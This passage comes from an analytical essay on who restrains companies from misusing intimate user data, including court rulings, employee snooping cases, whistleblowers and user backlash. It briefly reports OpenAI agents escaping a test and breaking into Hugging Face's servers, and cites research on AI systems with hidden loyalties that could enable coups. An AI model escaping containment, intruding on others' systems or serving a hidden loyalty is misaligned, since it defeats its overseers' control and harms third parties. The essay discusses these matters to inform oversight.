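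Google had resisted the government over user data before, notably in its 2006 fight over search queries. But examining 30 police demands a day earned the company nothing, and complying too readily with any of them risked bad publicity.

### Moving the record to the phone

In December 2023 Google announced in *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* that it would store each user's location history on that user's own device. Users who wanted a backup could keep one on Google's servers, encrypted so that Google couldn't read it. For people newly turning the feature on, Google cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three. It presented the changes as giving users more control and didn't mention the police. By July 2025 Google had moved or deleted all the histories on its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this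 data.

The cost of handling warrants and public pressure are both plausible reasons for the change. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many people feared that prosecutors would use location records to find women who had visited clinics. The next month, Google promised to delete such visits from Location History. EPIC says Google failed to keep its promises, and several groups asked the FTC to investigate and fine the company. Keeping the histories on phones meant that Google no longer had to recognise sensitive visits and delete them in time.

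These pressures all pushed Google toward the same decision, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most. Enterprise sales, which explain much of the Gmail decision, probably mattered little here because location history was a consumer feature. Google lost a source of data for location-based ads, but it could still use people's searches and internet connections to estimate where they were.

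The move also restrains Google more firmly than the Gmail decision did. Google could start using email for ads again by changing a policy and some software. To answer geofence warrants from Location History, it would have to rebuild the central database and persuade users to send it their records again.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Chatrie's challenge reached the Supreme Court after Google made the change. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the Court had to decide whether obtaining two hours of someone's location data from a company is a search. If it isn't, the police don't need a warrant.

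The government relied partly on the third-party doctrine, which holds that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court had applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Taken literally, the doctrine would let the police obtain without a warrant almost everything companies store about Nora, unless a statute such as the SCA required one. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records from a phone company.

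On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that the police had searched Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, reasoned that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101. She thought the short period made no difference, because even one trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer is private, and even a wiretap lasting a few minutes is a search. She also reasoned that Chatrie had not really shared the data with Google, comparing it to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. In her view, people don't give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

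Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but based it on property law. Google's terms described the data as the user's information and allowed users to edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch therefore considered the data Chatrie's property, much as a car still belongs to a driver who hands the keys to a valet.

Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented along with Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought Google was more like a bank, because it used the records for its own advertising and had told users that it might disclose them to the police. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his movements in public.

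If Alito's view prevailed, a company that used its customers' records for advertising would make it easier for the police to get those records without a warrant. Under Gorsuch's approach, a real right to delete records would strengthen the user's protection. The majority relied on neither point alone, but both could matter when courts consider other kinds of data.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court, which must consider whether the police had probable cause at each step and whether the warrant described each search precisely enough. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps failed this test. Chatrie may still gain nothing, because the trial court admitted the evidence on the ground that the police had relied on the warrant in good faith, and the appeals court could uphold that decision again.

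The holding also covers only phone location data. Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's search history or Amazon purchases, and the majority didn't answer. Chat logs resemble the emails and documents in Kagan's comparison, so her reasoning probably favours protecting them, but the Court hasn't ruled on them. Searches across all users' prompts would raise the same problem as geofence warrants, because they also start without a suspect. According to The Record, the decision could affect other technology companies that haven't changed their practices. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants.

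The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so even a broad reading of it would not limit how companies use data. It didn't stop Google from scanning email or using location records for advertising.

### What Google went on collecting

In 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google continued to store users' locations after they had turned off Location History, through a separate setting called Web & App Activity. State governments began to sue Google, and users brought claims over other kinds of tracking. The table shows the main privacy settlements and verdicts from 2022 to 2025.

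| Year | Who brought the claim | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Arizona | $85 million | Misleading users about location tracking |
| 2022 | 40 states | $391.5 million | Misleading users about location tracking |
| 2023 | California | $93 million | Misleading users about location tracking |
| 2024 | Users of Chrome's Incognito mode | No damages; Google agreed to delete billions of records | Tracking people who thought they were browsing privately |
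| 2025 | Texas | $1.375 billion | Tracking locations and Incognito browsing, and collecting face and voice data |
| 2025 | About 98 million users (jury verdict) | $425.7 million | Collecting data from apps after users had turned tracking off |

These sums total about $2.4 billion, roughly two and a half days of 2024 revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google said it would appeal the jury's verdict.

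Much of the conduct in the location cases predates the move to on-device storage, so those settlements don't show that Google broke its newer promises. The jury's verdict is more telling because it covers 2016 to 2024, a period that includes both the Gmail decision and the Location History announcement. During that time, Google collected data from people who had switched off a tracking setting, through Google software that other companies had built into their apps. Google uses that kind of data to measure whether its advertisements work, which makes it hard to give up. Google evidently gave up some intimate data without becoming more cautious about the rest.

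### When trust is worth more than the data

Google disclosed the scanning in its terms, so the inequality adapted from Becker no longer needs a probability of detection. Business incentives restrain a holder from using data when the lost trust and legal trouble would outweigh the extra earnings, meaning those beyond what the company could make with other data it already has.

Suppose scanning email earned Google 10 cents a year more per user than choosing ads by search history. With 1.2 billion users, that would be $120 million. Suppose also that its 3 million business customers paid an average of $500 a year, or $1.5 billion in total, and that distrust of the scanning would drive away one in ten. Google would lose $150 million in sales to gain $120 million in advertising, so it would stop scanning. If scanning earned 15 cents more per user, the gain would be $180 million and Google would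 continue, even though its users would dislike the practice just as much. Only the numbers of users and customers are real, and the calculation leaves out the costs of providing either service.

Google gained little extra from scanning email because it already had data from its search and video businesses. A company that knows its users mainly through their chat logs has no such substitute, so it would give up more by not using those logs.

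The lost trust that mattered was that of business customers, who paid for the service and could choose Microsoft. Free users had put up with the scanning for 13 years. They benefited in 2017 largely because business customers found it hard to tell the free and paid versions of Gmail apart. A company that can convince businesses that their data is separate and safe has much less reason to extend the same protection to everyone else.

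## Employees who looked, and employees who objected, from Uber to the AI companies

Fines and lost customers affect a company as a whole, but individual employees can also misuse data on their own. For instance, a support agent at the ride-hailing company Nora uses might know her husband and look up her two trips to the oncology clinic. Employees can also hinder management's attempts to misuse data, by refusing to help or by telling someone outside the company.

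### Open access at Uber, Ring and Facebook

In 2014 Uber employees could easily open an internal tool called God View, which identified drivers and passengers and showed them moving across a map in real time. Johana Bhuiyan, a BuzzFeed reporter, said that Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber in New York, met her as she stepped out of her car and told her he had been tracking her. Her complaint led New York's attorney general to investigate, according to HuffPost's *Uber Settles Investigation Into Creepy 'God View' Tracking Program*.

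The attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said in CBS News' *Uber agrees to settlement in "God View" privacy case* that the resulting settlement protected riders from "potential abuse by company executives and staff". Uber had to encrypt riders' locations. E-Commerce Times' *Uber Settles With New York AG After ‘Playing God’ With Data* reports that it also had to make employees pass a second identity check before seeing sensitive information about riders. Uber paid $20,000 for reporting a theft of drivers' data months late, but paid nothing for the tracking.

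Uber had already promised, in November 2014, that specialists were monitoring employees' access "on an ongoing basis". The FTC later alleged that this was false. Uber built an automated monitoring system the following month but didn't design or staff it well enough to work, and abandoned it within a year. For more than nine months after that, it rarely checked what employees were looking at. During one six-month period it watched only the accounts of certain high-profile users, including its own executives, so an employee could have opened Nora's account unobserved. Ward Spangenberg, a former forensic investigator at Uber, declared in a 2016 lawsuit against the company that employees had been able to follow politicians, celebrities and their own former partners. Uber's 2017 settlement with the FTC carried no fine, but it required independent audits every two years for 20 years, as Facebook's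 first order had.

Access was even wider at Ring, a maker of home security cameras that Amazon bought in 2018. Until July 2017, every Ring employee, and every contractor at a firm in Ukraine, could watch, download and share any customer's videos, according to the FTC complaint quoted by Good Morning America. One employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, some of them colleagues. CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges* reports that he looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A female colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring eventually fired the employee.

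The FTC said Ring couldn't determine how many other employees had done the same, because it had no basic system for monitoring who watched which videos. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled in 2023 for $5.8 million, to be refunded to customers. Ring also had to delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, much as Everalbum had to delete its face recognition models.

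The best account of such abuse at Facebook is in *An Ugly Truth* (2021), by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang. It reports that between January 2014 and August 2015 Facebook dismissed 52 employees for abusing their access to user data, about one every 12 days. Most were men looking up women who interested them. One engineer used the system to find a woman who had left him after a quarrel on holiday. More than 16,000 employees had access to users' private data at the time, and Alex Stamos, the new head of security, proposed cutting that number to below 5,000. In 2018 Facebook dismissed a security engineer after an outside security consultant publicly accused him of using his access to stalk women.

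### Engineers who needed access

Giving fewer people access would have helped less at Google and Twitter, where two of the worst offenders were site reliability engineers. These engineers keep a service running, and they may need to look almost anywhere in it to find a fault.

Google dismissed one of these engineers in July 2010 for breaking its privacy rules. Gawker, which broke the story that September, reported that he had looked into accounts, including call records, contact lists and chats, belonging to at least four teenagers he knew through a technology group. He apparently taunted one boy with what he had found. Google acted after it received complaints. It said it was greatly increasing the time it spent auditing its logs, and that a limited number of people would always need this kind of access.

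In the Twitter case, the US Justice Department charged Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer, with looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudi government in 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has never stood trial. His colleague Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with media partners in the Middle East, accepted a luxury watch and at least $200,000 from a Saudi official and looked up the email address and phone number behind a prominent critic's account. A San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Western intelligence officials had reportedly warned Twitter about Alzabarah, and there is no public evidence that its own systems detected him first.

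A victim, a colleague or an outsider seems to have raised the alarm in all these cases except most of the Facebook dismissals. Facebook's large number of dismissals may mean that its staff behaved worse, or that the company looked harder for abuse. A company with no known abuse may, like Ring, have kept no records that could reveal it.

### What access controls catch

Since these scandals, large data holders have mostly adopted some combination of four controls. Least-privilege access gives each employee only the records a task requires, and only while the task lasts. If Nora asks for a refund, the agent handling her request can open only the record of that trip, and loses access when the case closes. Employees must also enter a reason, such as a case number, before they open a record. The system logs each query with the employee's name and the time, and auditors compare the logs with the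 reasons.

These controls work well against casual snooping. The support agent who knows Nora's husband has no case number for her, and if he knows that auditors read the logs, he probably won't try to look her up. The Ring employee would have stood out within days, because he opened thousands of videos, all from women, and no customer had asked him to.

They work less well against someone with a good excuse. An engineer can say he is investigating a fault, and an agent who opens Nora's record for a genuine refund can remember the clinic's address. False alarms are also a problem, because most lookups are proper. Suppose 2,000 employees each open 50 records a day, and ten of those 100,000 lookups are improper. An alarm that flags 90% of the improper lookups and only 1% of the proper ones would go off about 1,009 times a day, and only nine of those alerts would be for improper lookups. If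 each alert takes an auditor ten minutes, the company would need 21 full-time auditors, who would spend 99% of their time reviewing proper lookups. A similar workload may explain why Uber left its alerts unanswered.

Outside auditors depend heavily on what the company shows them. PricewaterhouseCoopers passed Facebook's controls while Cambridge Analytica had Facebook users' data. Uber suffered a second, larger breach in late 2016, while FTC investigators were already examining its security, and kept the breach from them for about a year.

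OpenAI and Anthropic both say that only authorised staff may read users' chats, for limited purposes such as investigating abuse. Contractors also read some chats, with a provider's approval, to improve its models. Uber published a similar policy in 2014, and outsiders couldn't tell that nobody was enforcing it. No case of an AI provider's employee browsing chats for private reasons seems to have become public, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, for the reasons Ring illustrates. AI companies may still have insiders who spy. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder behind a television to capture executives' conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the alleged target was company secrets, not chat logs.

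### How many people an abuse needs

Access controls protect users from employees but not from the company, because when management orders a search, the employee has an approved reason and the log shows nothing wrong. The remaining safeguard is that somebody may object to the order.

In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for US intelligence. Its sources were mostly former employees. Marissa Mayer, the chief executive, had obeyed a government demand and asked the company's email engineers to write the program without telling the security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Stamos, who then ran security at Yahoo, resigned when he learned that Yahoo had built it, and moved to Facebook. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that no such scanning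 existed on its systems.

If the report is right, Yahoo's management understood the risk of involving too many people. Suppose that an abuse needs the help of n employees and that each refuses or leaks with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, the chance that everyone goes along with a plan is about 86% when it needs three people and 8% when it needs 50. So a plan that needs 50 people will probably fail or be exposed, even though 19 in 20 employees would go along with it.

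Nobody has measured q, and the independence assumption is doubtful. Employees of one company share a culture, read the same rumours and fear the same boss. A manager can pick people he trusts, or divide the work so that nobody sees its purpose. If members of half the teams never object, and each member of the other teams objects with probability 10%, the average is still 5%, but the chance that a team of 50 stays silent rises from 8% to about 50%. For a team of three, it remains 86%. Correlation therefore weakens the protection that large teams provide but hardly affects small teams, which had little protection to begin with. Correlation can also help users when one person's refusal gives others the courage to object.

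The formula also overstates how well refusals prevent abuse, because it assumes that any refusal stops it. A refusal does so only if the company can't find someone else to do the work. Yahoo's users didn't learn why Stamos had resigned until more than a year later.

### When software does the reading

The imaginary email company that wanted a committee chair's secrets needed 400 investigators. If each has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that all 400 keep quiet is about one in a billion. If a language model does the reading and only five people run the project, the chance that all five keep quiet is 77%. Removing 395 people who might have objected probably matters more than saving their wages.

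*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about a much larger crime. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The paper argues that AI systems able to do their work would remove that check, particularly if a few leaders have exclusive access to the best systems or can build in a hidden loyalty to themselves. Searching chat logs is far easier than running a coup, so a provider could do it without human help much earlier.

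The same software can also audit employees' use of the data. It could check each of those 1,009 daily alerts against the case files in seconds, without boredom or personal ties affecting the result. That should make insider misuse considerably easier to catch. It helps much less against the company's own use of the data, because the company runs the auditor and can exempt a project from it. The auditor would need to report to someone management can't overrule, such as a regulator or an independent assessor.

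Developers can also train a model to refuse, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends for attempts to seize power. In principle, a model that won't compile dossiers on users would replace some of the employees who might have objected. But copies of a model share the same weights, so if one accepts an instruction, the others very probably will too. Fifty copies that each have a 5% chance of refusing therefore offer little more protection than one person with the same chance. The provider can also retrain the model or keep a version without the refusal, though a few engineers would still have to agree to do that work.

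Better monitoring also makes it harder for employees to object, because a system that detects an engineer opening Nora's chats will also detect an engineer copying evidence that his employer is searching them.

### What protects an employee who objects

OpenAI staff have said publicly that they feel a responsibility to the people who trust them with their data. There is no reason to doubt that most of them mean it, and before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some employees urged managers to tell the police about the shooter's account. It is harder to know what they would do if objecting meant losing their jobs.

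AI company employees have organised on a large scale at least once. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter about being able to slow the development of the most advanced AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so signing it carried little risk. The letter still shows that employees can coordinate, which would matter if they ever agreed that their employer was abusing chat logs.

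An earlier letter met more resistance. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower law protected only people who reported illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In response to the letter, it pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board committee on safety (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

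Internal channels can work, but management controls them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies in which executives support a team of idealists, lose interest when its work gets in the way of business, and dissolve it after some of its members speak out. Frances Haugen, who gave thousands of Facebook's internal documents to journalists and regulators in 2021, had gone through that cycle at the company.

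In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank, explains that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not those who go to the press or a private organisation. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. There is a good argument for his view when user data is involved, because an employee who gives chat logs to an outsider as proof exposes the people he wants to protect. But it took an insider talking to journalists to expose Cambridge Analytica.

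California's 2025 AI safety law added protections for AI workers, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The law is also about catastrophic risks, so an employee worried about the privacy of chats would mostly have to rely on the state's general whistleblower rules, which require a reasonable belief that the employer is breaking the law. If the provider's terms of service openly permit the use he objects to, he may have nothing illegal to report.

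Even a protected employee has to prove why they lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

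### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its own agents, which had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

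OpenAI says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

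The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it fired him because of the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says a manager accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

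OpenAI told Wang that she had read an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, gives their account of what happened. The executive had given Wang access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept arriving mixed in with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and reported it within minutes. If that account is accurate, OpenAI clearly failed to apply least-privilege access, because it left a permission in place after the task had ended.

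Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. The researchers may have broken rules that OpenAI was still writing, as Korbak and colleagues suggest when they say that policies for the investigation were developing in real time. None of the published allegations concerns users' chats. Nora would want her AI provider to have a strict rule against unauthorised access to sensitive information, but such a rule also gives management a respectable reason to dismiss a critic. Publishing the specific grounds for a dismissal would help colleagues tell whether the person was fired for snooping or for dissent.

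Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. OpenAI's leadership denies punishing dissent, and an internal memo it shared with NPR says it "strongly" agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include more openness with outside safety groups. Whatever the company intended, employees now have to guess what dissent could get them dismissed. If that uncertainty cut each person's chance of objecting to an abuse from 5% to 2%, the chance that nobody on a team of 50 would object would rise from 8% to 36%.

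## User backlash from WhatsApp's 2021 terms to exposed AI chats

Users can object too, and they greatly outnumber employees. The prospect of losing money if enough of them leave might restrain a company. Gmail's free users complained about scanning for 13 years but mostly stayed. In January 2021 WhatsApp, the messaging app that Facebook had bought in 2014, notified its users that they had to accept new terms or lose the service, and they reacted much more strongly than Gmail's users had.

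### What the terms changed

WhatsApp's notice gave users until 8 February 2021 to accept the new terms. Many believed that Facebook would get their contacts and location, or even read their messages. DW's *WhatsApp delays privacy changes after backlash* (2021) reported that the terms would let WhatsApp share users' locations and phone numbers with its parent company. Appfigures' *The Most Downloaded Mobile Apps in January 2021* said the terms vaguely mentioned handing over everyone's contact list.

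WhatsApp's *Giving More Time For Our Recent Update* (2021) denied most of this. Encryption kept WhatsApp and Facebook from reading personal messages, and WhatsApp said it couldn't see shared locations and didn't give Facebook people's contacts. The changes concerned messages to businesses. If Nora asked a shop about a delivery, the shop might use Facebook's services to handle her questions.

Facebook had been receiving other data about WhatsApp users, such as their phone numbers, since 2016. WhatsApp briefly let people opt out that year, and the 2021 terms dropped the reference to this expired option. *WhatsApp delays new privacy policy as users flee to rival apps*, a CNN report carried by KION, therefore concluded that Facebook would get no more data than before. India's competition authority compared the 2021 terms with the 2016 ones and concluded that optional sharing had become mandatory.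 Both readings are defensible. For someone who joined in 2019, the sharing stayed the same, but she had never had a choice about it and now had to agree to it explicitly.

So the larger change came in 2016. It went mostly unnoticed, according to Be Connected's *What does the WhatsApp privacy update mean for you?* (2021), an Australian government guide.

### The rush to Signal and Telegram

Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, had about 7.5 million downloads from 6 to 10 January, more than 40 times as many as in the week before, according to eMarketer's *WhatsApp*. Telegram gained 25 million users in 72 hours, a daily rate more than five times its usual one in 2020 (S&P Global (2021)). It was the world's most downloaded app in January, with 63 million downloads, while WhatsApp fell from third place to fifth (NDTV (2021)). Appfigures estimates that WhatsApp's new downloads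 were down 30% for much of the month.

On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May. Turkey's competition authority had already opened an investigation, but how quickly WhatsApp acted suggests that the downloads of rival apps mattered more. A messaging app has particular reason to fear losing users, because each person who leaves makes it less useful to those who remain. WhatsApp could see its rivals growing but couldn't know how many more users would leave.

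In early May WhatsApp said it wouldn't delete the accounts of people who refused the new terms, but that they would lose some functions after several weeks of reminders. Later that month it dropped the plan to limit functions too. The Next Web's *WhatsApp says it won’t limit functionality if you refuse its privacy policy* (2021) quotes the company attributing the change to "recent discussions with various authorities and privacy experts". By then India had asked it to withdraw the policy, German authorities had prohibited some processing of WhatsApp users' data, and Turkey had forced it to delay the policy.

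WhatsApp delayed its 2021 terms after users objected, but never withdrew them. Regulators won most of the later concessions. *Consumer protection*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that WhatsApp promised European authorities to make future updates easier to reject and confirmed that it didn't share personal data with other Meta companies for advertising.

In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India found that WhatsApp had abused its dominant position. It fined the company ₹213 crore, about $25 million, and banned it from sharing data with Meta for advertising for five years. An appeals tribunal cancelled the ban but kept the fine and a requirement to give users a choice. Thyagarajan reports in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order* that WhatsApp agreed in February 2026, five years after its 2021 terms, to offer that choice by 16 March.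 Appeals by both sides were still pending.

### How many people left

Downloads of a rival app are weak evidence that people left WhatsApp, since a phone can hold several messaging apps. Carla Griggio, Midas Nouwens and Clemens Klokmose studied what WhatsApp users did after the announcement. Aarhus University's *Are we really free to choose how we communicate online?* reports that about 26% wanted to switch because of the update, a quarter of those succeeded, and only 0.5% of all the users uninstalled WhatsApp. Most of those who succeeded must therefore have moved some of their conversations elsewhere and kept WhatsApp for the rest.

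If that 0.5% had held for all of WhatsApp's 2 billion users, 10 million people would have uninstalled it, fewer than half the number who joined Telegram in three days. The researchers attribute the low rate mainly to network effects. Nora can install Signal in a minute, but her sister, her school's staff group and her plumber would all have to install it too before it could replace WhatsApp for her. In Brazil, where practically everyone who used a messaging app used WhatsApp, 13.7% of respondents to a survey cited by eMarketer said they planned to stop using it.

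WhatsApp grew from 2 billion monthly users in 2020 to more than 3 billion in spring 2025, according to *WhatsApp crosses 3 billion monthly users as Meta doubles down on AI* (Akintaro, 2025). Meta no longer regularly publishes figures for each app, so that remains the latest milestone. WhatsApp might have grown faster without the 2021 backlash, but any lasting damage is too small to see in its totals.

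### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's users had reacted similarly in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) surveyed American adults about ten weeks after the story broke. Of those who used Facebook, 54% had adjusted their privacy settings in the past year, 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Among users under 30, 44% had deleted it.

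Facebook's own count of daily users in the United States and Canada barely changed. *Facebook Escapes Recent Data Privacy Scandals with Big Profit Gain* (Vanian, 2018) gives 184 million at the end of 2017 and 185 million in the first quarter of 2018. The scandal broke only two weeks before that quarter ended, so the second quarter is a better test, and PYMNTS's *Facebook Q2 Earnings* gives the same 185 million for it. If one in four of these users had actually left, Facebook would have lost more than 45 million people.

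| | First quarter of 2018 | First quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users worldwide | 1.45 billion | 1.56 billion |
| Monthly users worldwide | 2.20 billion | 2.38 billion |
| Revenue | $12.0 billion | $15.1 billion |

These results, from Facebook (2018) and Facebook (2019), don't necessarily contradict the survey. Pew asked about the whole previous year, so some people had deleted the app before the scandal or for unrelated reasons, such as to waste less time. People who delete an app can also reinstall it or use the website, and someone who cuts back from an hour a day to five minutes still counts as a daily user. Advertisers would eventually notice that kind of decline in use, but they spent 26% more than a year earlier.

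Facebook lost 3 million daily users in Europe in the second quarter of 2018, about 1% of its total there. Its finance chief attributed the loss to the GDPR, according to VentureBeat. To comply with the law, Facebook had to ask Europeans to review how it used their data, and seeing this may have led some to leave. That summer Facebook's shares fell 20% after it reported disappointing growth, wiping out more than $120 billion of market value (The Quint's *Data Mishaps Finally Take a Toll on Facebook’s Revenue & User Base* (2018)). That was 24 times the fine Facebook later paid the FTC. Investors evidently punish a company whose growth falters, so an exodus of users would be a severe penalty. But no exodus followed Cambridge Analytica, and the scandal's largest cost may yet be the $25 billion penalty in Business Standard's *US court orders Meta to pay $25 bn for misleading users* (2026).

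### Why concern doesn't turn into departure

The "privacy paradox" is researchers' name for this gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, 2017) describes a well-known experiment at MIT in which some students were offered a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made them less likely to give fake addresses, and those who had said they cared about privacy responded much like the rest. One conclusion is that people care much less about privacy than they say.

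That conclusion is premature. The students were giving away their friends' privacy, and email addresses are much less sensitive than medical records. The Aarhus results also show that some people tried to leave and failed, which suggests that the difficulty of leaving stopped them more than indifference did.

People also can't react to a harm they don't know about. A clinic's website may report Nora's visit to Facebook through tracking code without any visible sign to her. *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022) describes a study in which participants looked through Facebook's own tool for showing users what other companies had told it about them. Many then intended to do more to protect themselves, though the study didn't measure whether they did. It also found that the tool still showed too little and that users had few real choices. Still, the results suggest that some people who seem indifferent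 don't know what companies share about them.

People who don't understand how services handle their data can also switch to a less private one. *Narratives* (2022) examined Reddit posts and found that in January 2021 many people saw Telegram as the private alternative to WhatsApp, although Telegram's privacy policy also provided for collecting user data. Telegram doesn't encrypt ordinary chats end to end, and someone posting in Reddit's Signal forum asked why only its "secret chat" had good encryption. Some people who left WhatsApp therefore gave Telegram access to messages that WhatsApp couldn't have read.

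### Chats that became public in 2025

In 2025, ChatGPT users were unpleasantly surprised to learn that Google listed some of their conversations. ChatGPT already let people share a conversation by sending a link. OpenAI added a checkbox that also let search engines list the linked page, but explained this in small print. At the end of July, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some about addiction or abuse, and a researcher later collected nearly 100,000. OpenAI hadn't attached users' names, but details about someone's job or marriage can still identify them.

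OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the report and asked search engines to drop the pages. It couldn't remove copies that people had already saved. Three weeks later, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's share button had no separate checkbox for search engines, which probably helps explain the larger number.

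Meta's case was stranger because the feature was designed to publish chats. The Meta AI app came out in April 2025 with a "discover" feed that let users see how others were using AI, according to Value the Markets' *Meta's first quarter earnings, revenue beat Wall Street's expectations*. A chat appeared there only if the user chose to share it, but many users evidently didn't understand the choice. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that sharing looked like saving a personal copy. People shared medical, financial and confessional conversations, often from identifiable accounts, though nobody has published a reliable count.

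In June, about seven weeks after the launch and within days of critical press coverage, Meta added a warning but kept the feed. SMEX objected that the warning appeared only once and was easy to miss, and that the design was still confusing.

OpenAI probably moved further and faster than Meta because it earned almost nothing from listing chats in search results, while Meta needed people's posts to make its app social. Neither episode visibly hurt demand. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025 and 800 million in October. Most of them had never shared a chat and could reasonably conclude that the problem didn't affect them.

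### Leaving a chatbot that remembers

Nora could leave her chatbot more easily than WhatsApp, because her friends wouldn't have to switch with her and several rivals offer models of similar quality. If the strength of a backlash depends mainly on how easily users can leave, AI providers have more reason to fear one than WhatsApp did.

But chatbots now have memory, a feature that stores facts about a user from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. After three years, Nora's chatbot might have stored facts about her diagnosis, her husband's temper, her debts and the kinds of advice she ignores, all of which a new chatbot would lack. She can download her history, as the volunteers in the study by Karnam and colleagues did, and give it to the new provider. In March 2026, Anthropic released a tool for importing memories from other chatbots. Tools like this make switching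 easier, but they also give a second company the same intimate record.

Leaving also protects only what a user hasn't yet told the provider. The provider still has everything she already said unless she deletes her account and it really erases the data. The threat to leave is therefore weakest for users with the longest histories, who have the most to lose from abuse and the most to rebuild elsewhere.

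The best evidence that people will switch AI providers comes from early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and at the end of February OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

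Memory clearly didn't make the threat to leave empty. But the figure covers only one day, uninstalling an app doesn't close an account, and many people were probably protesting against the military or the government more than they were worrying about their own chats. There seem to be no public figures on how many stayed away, or on how many people have left any chatbot specifically over privacy.

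### The advantage of changing things quietly

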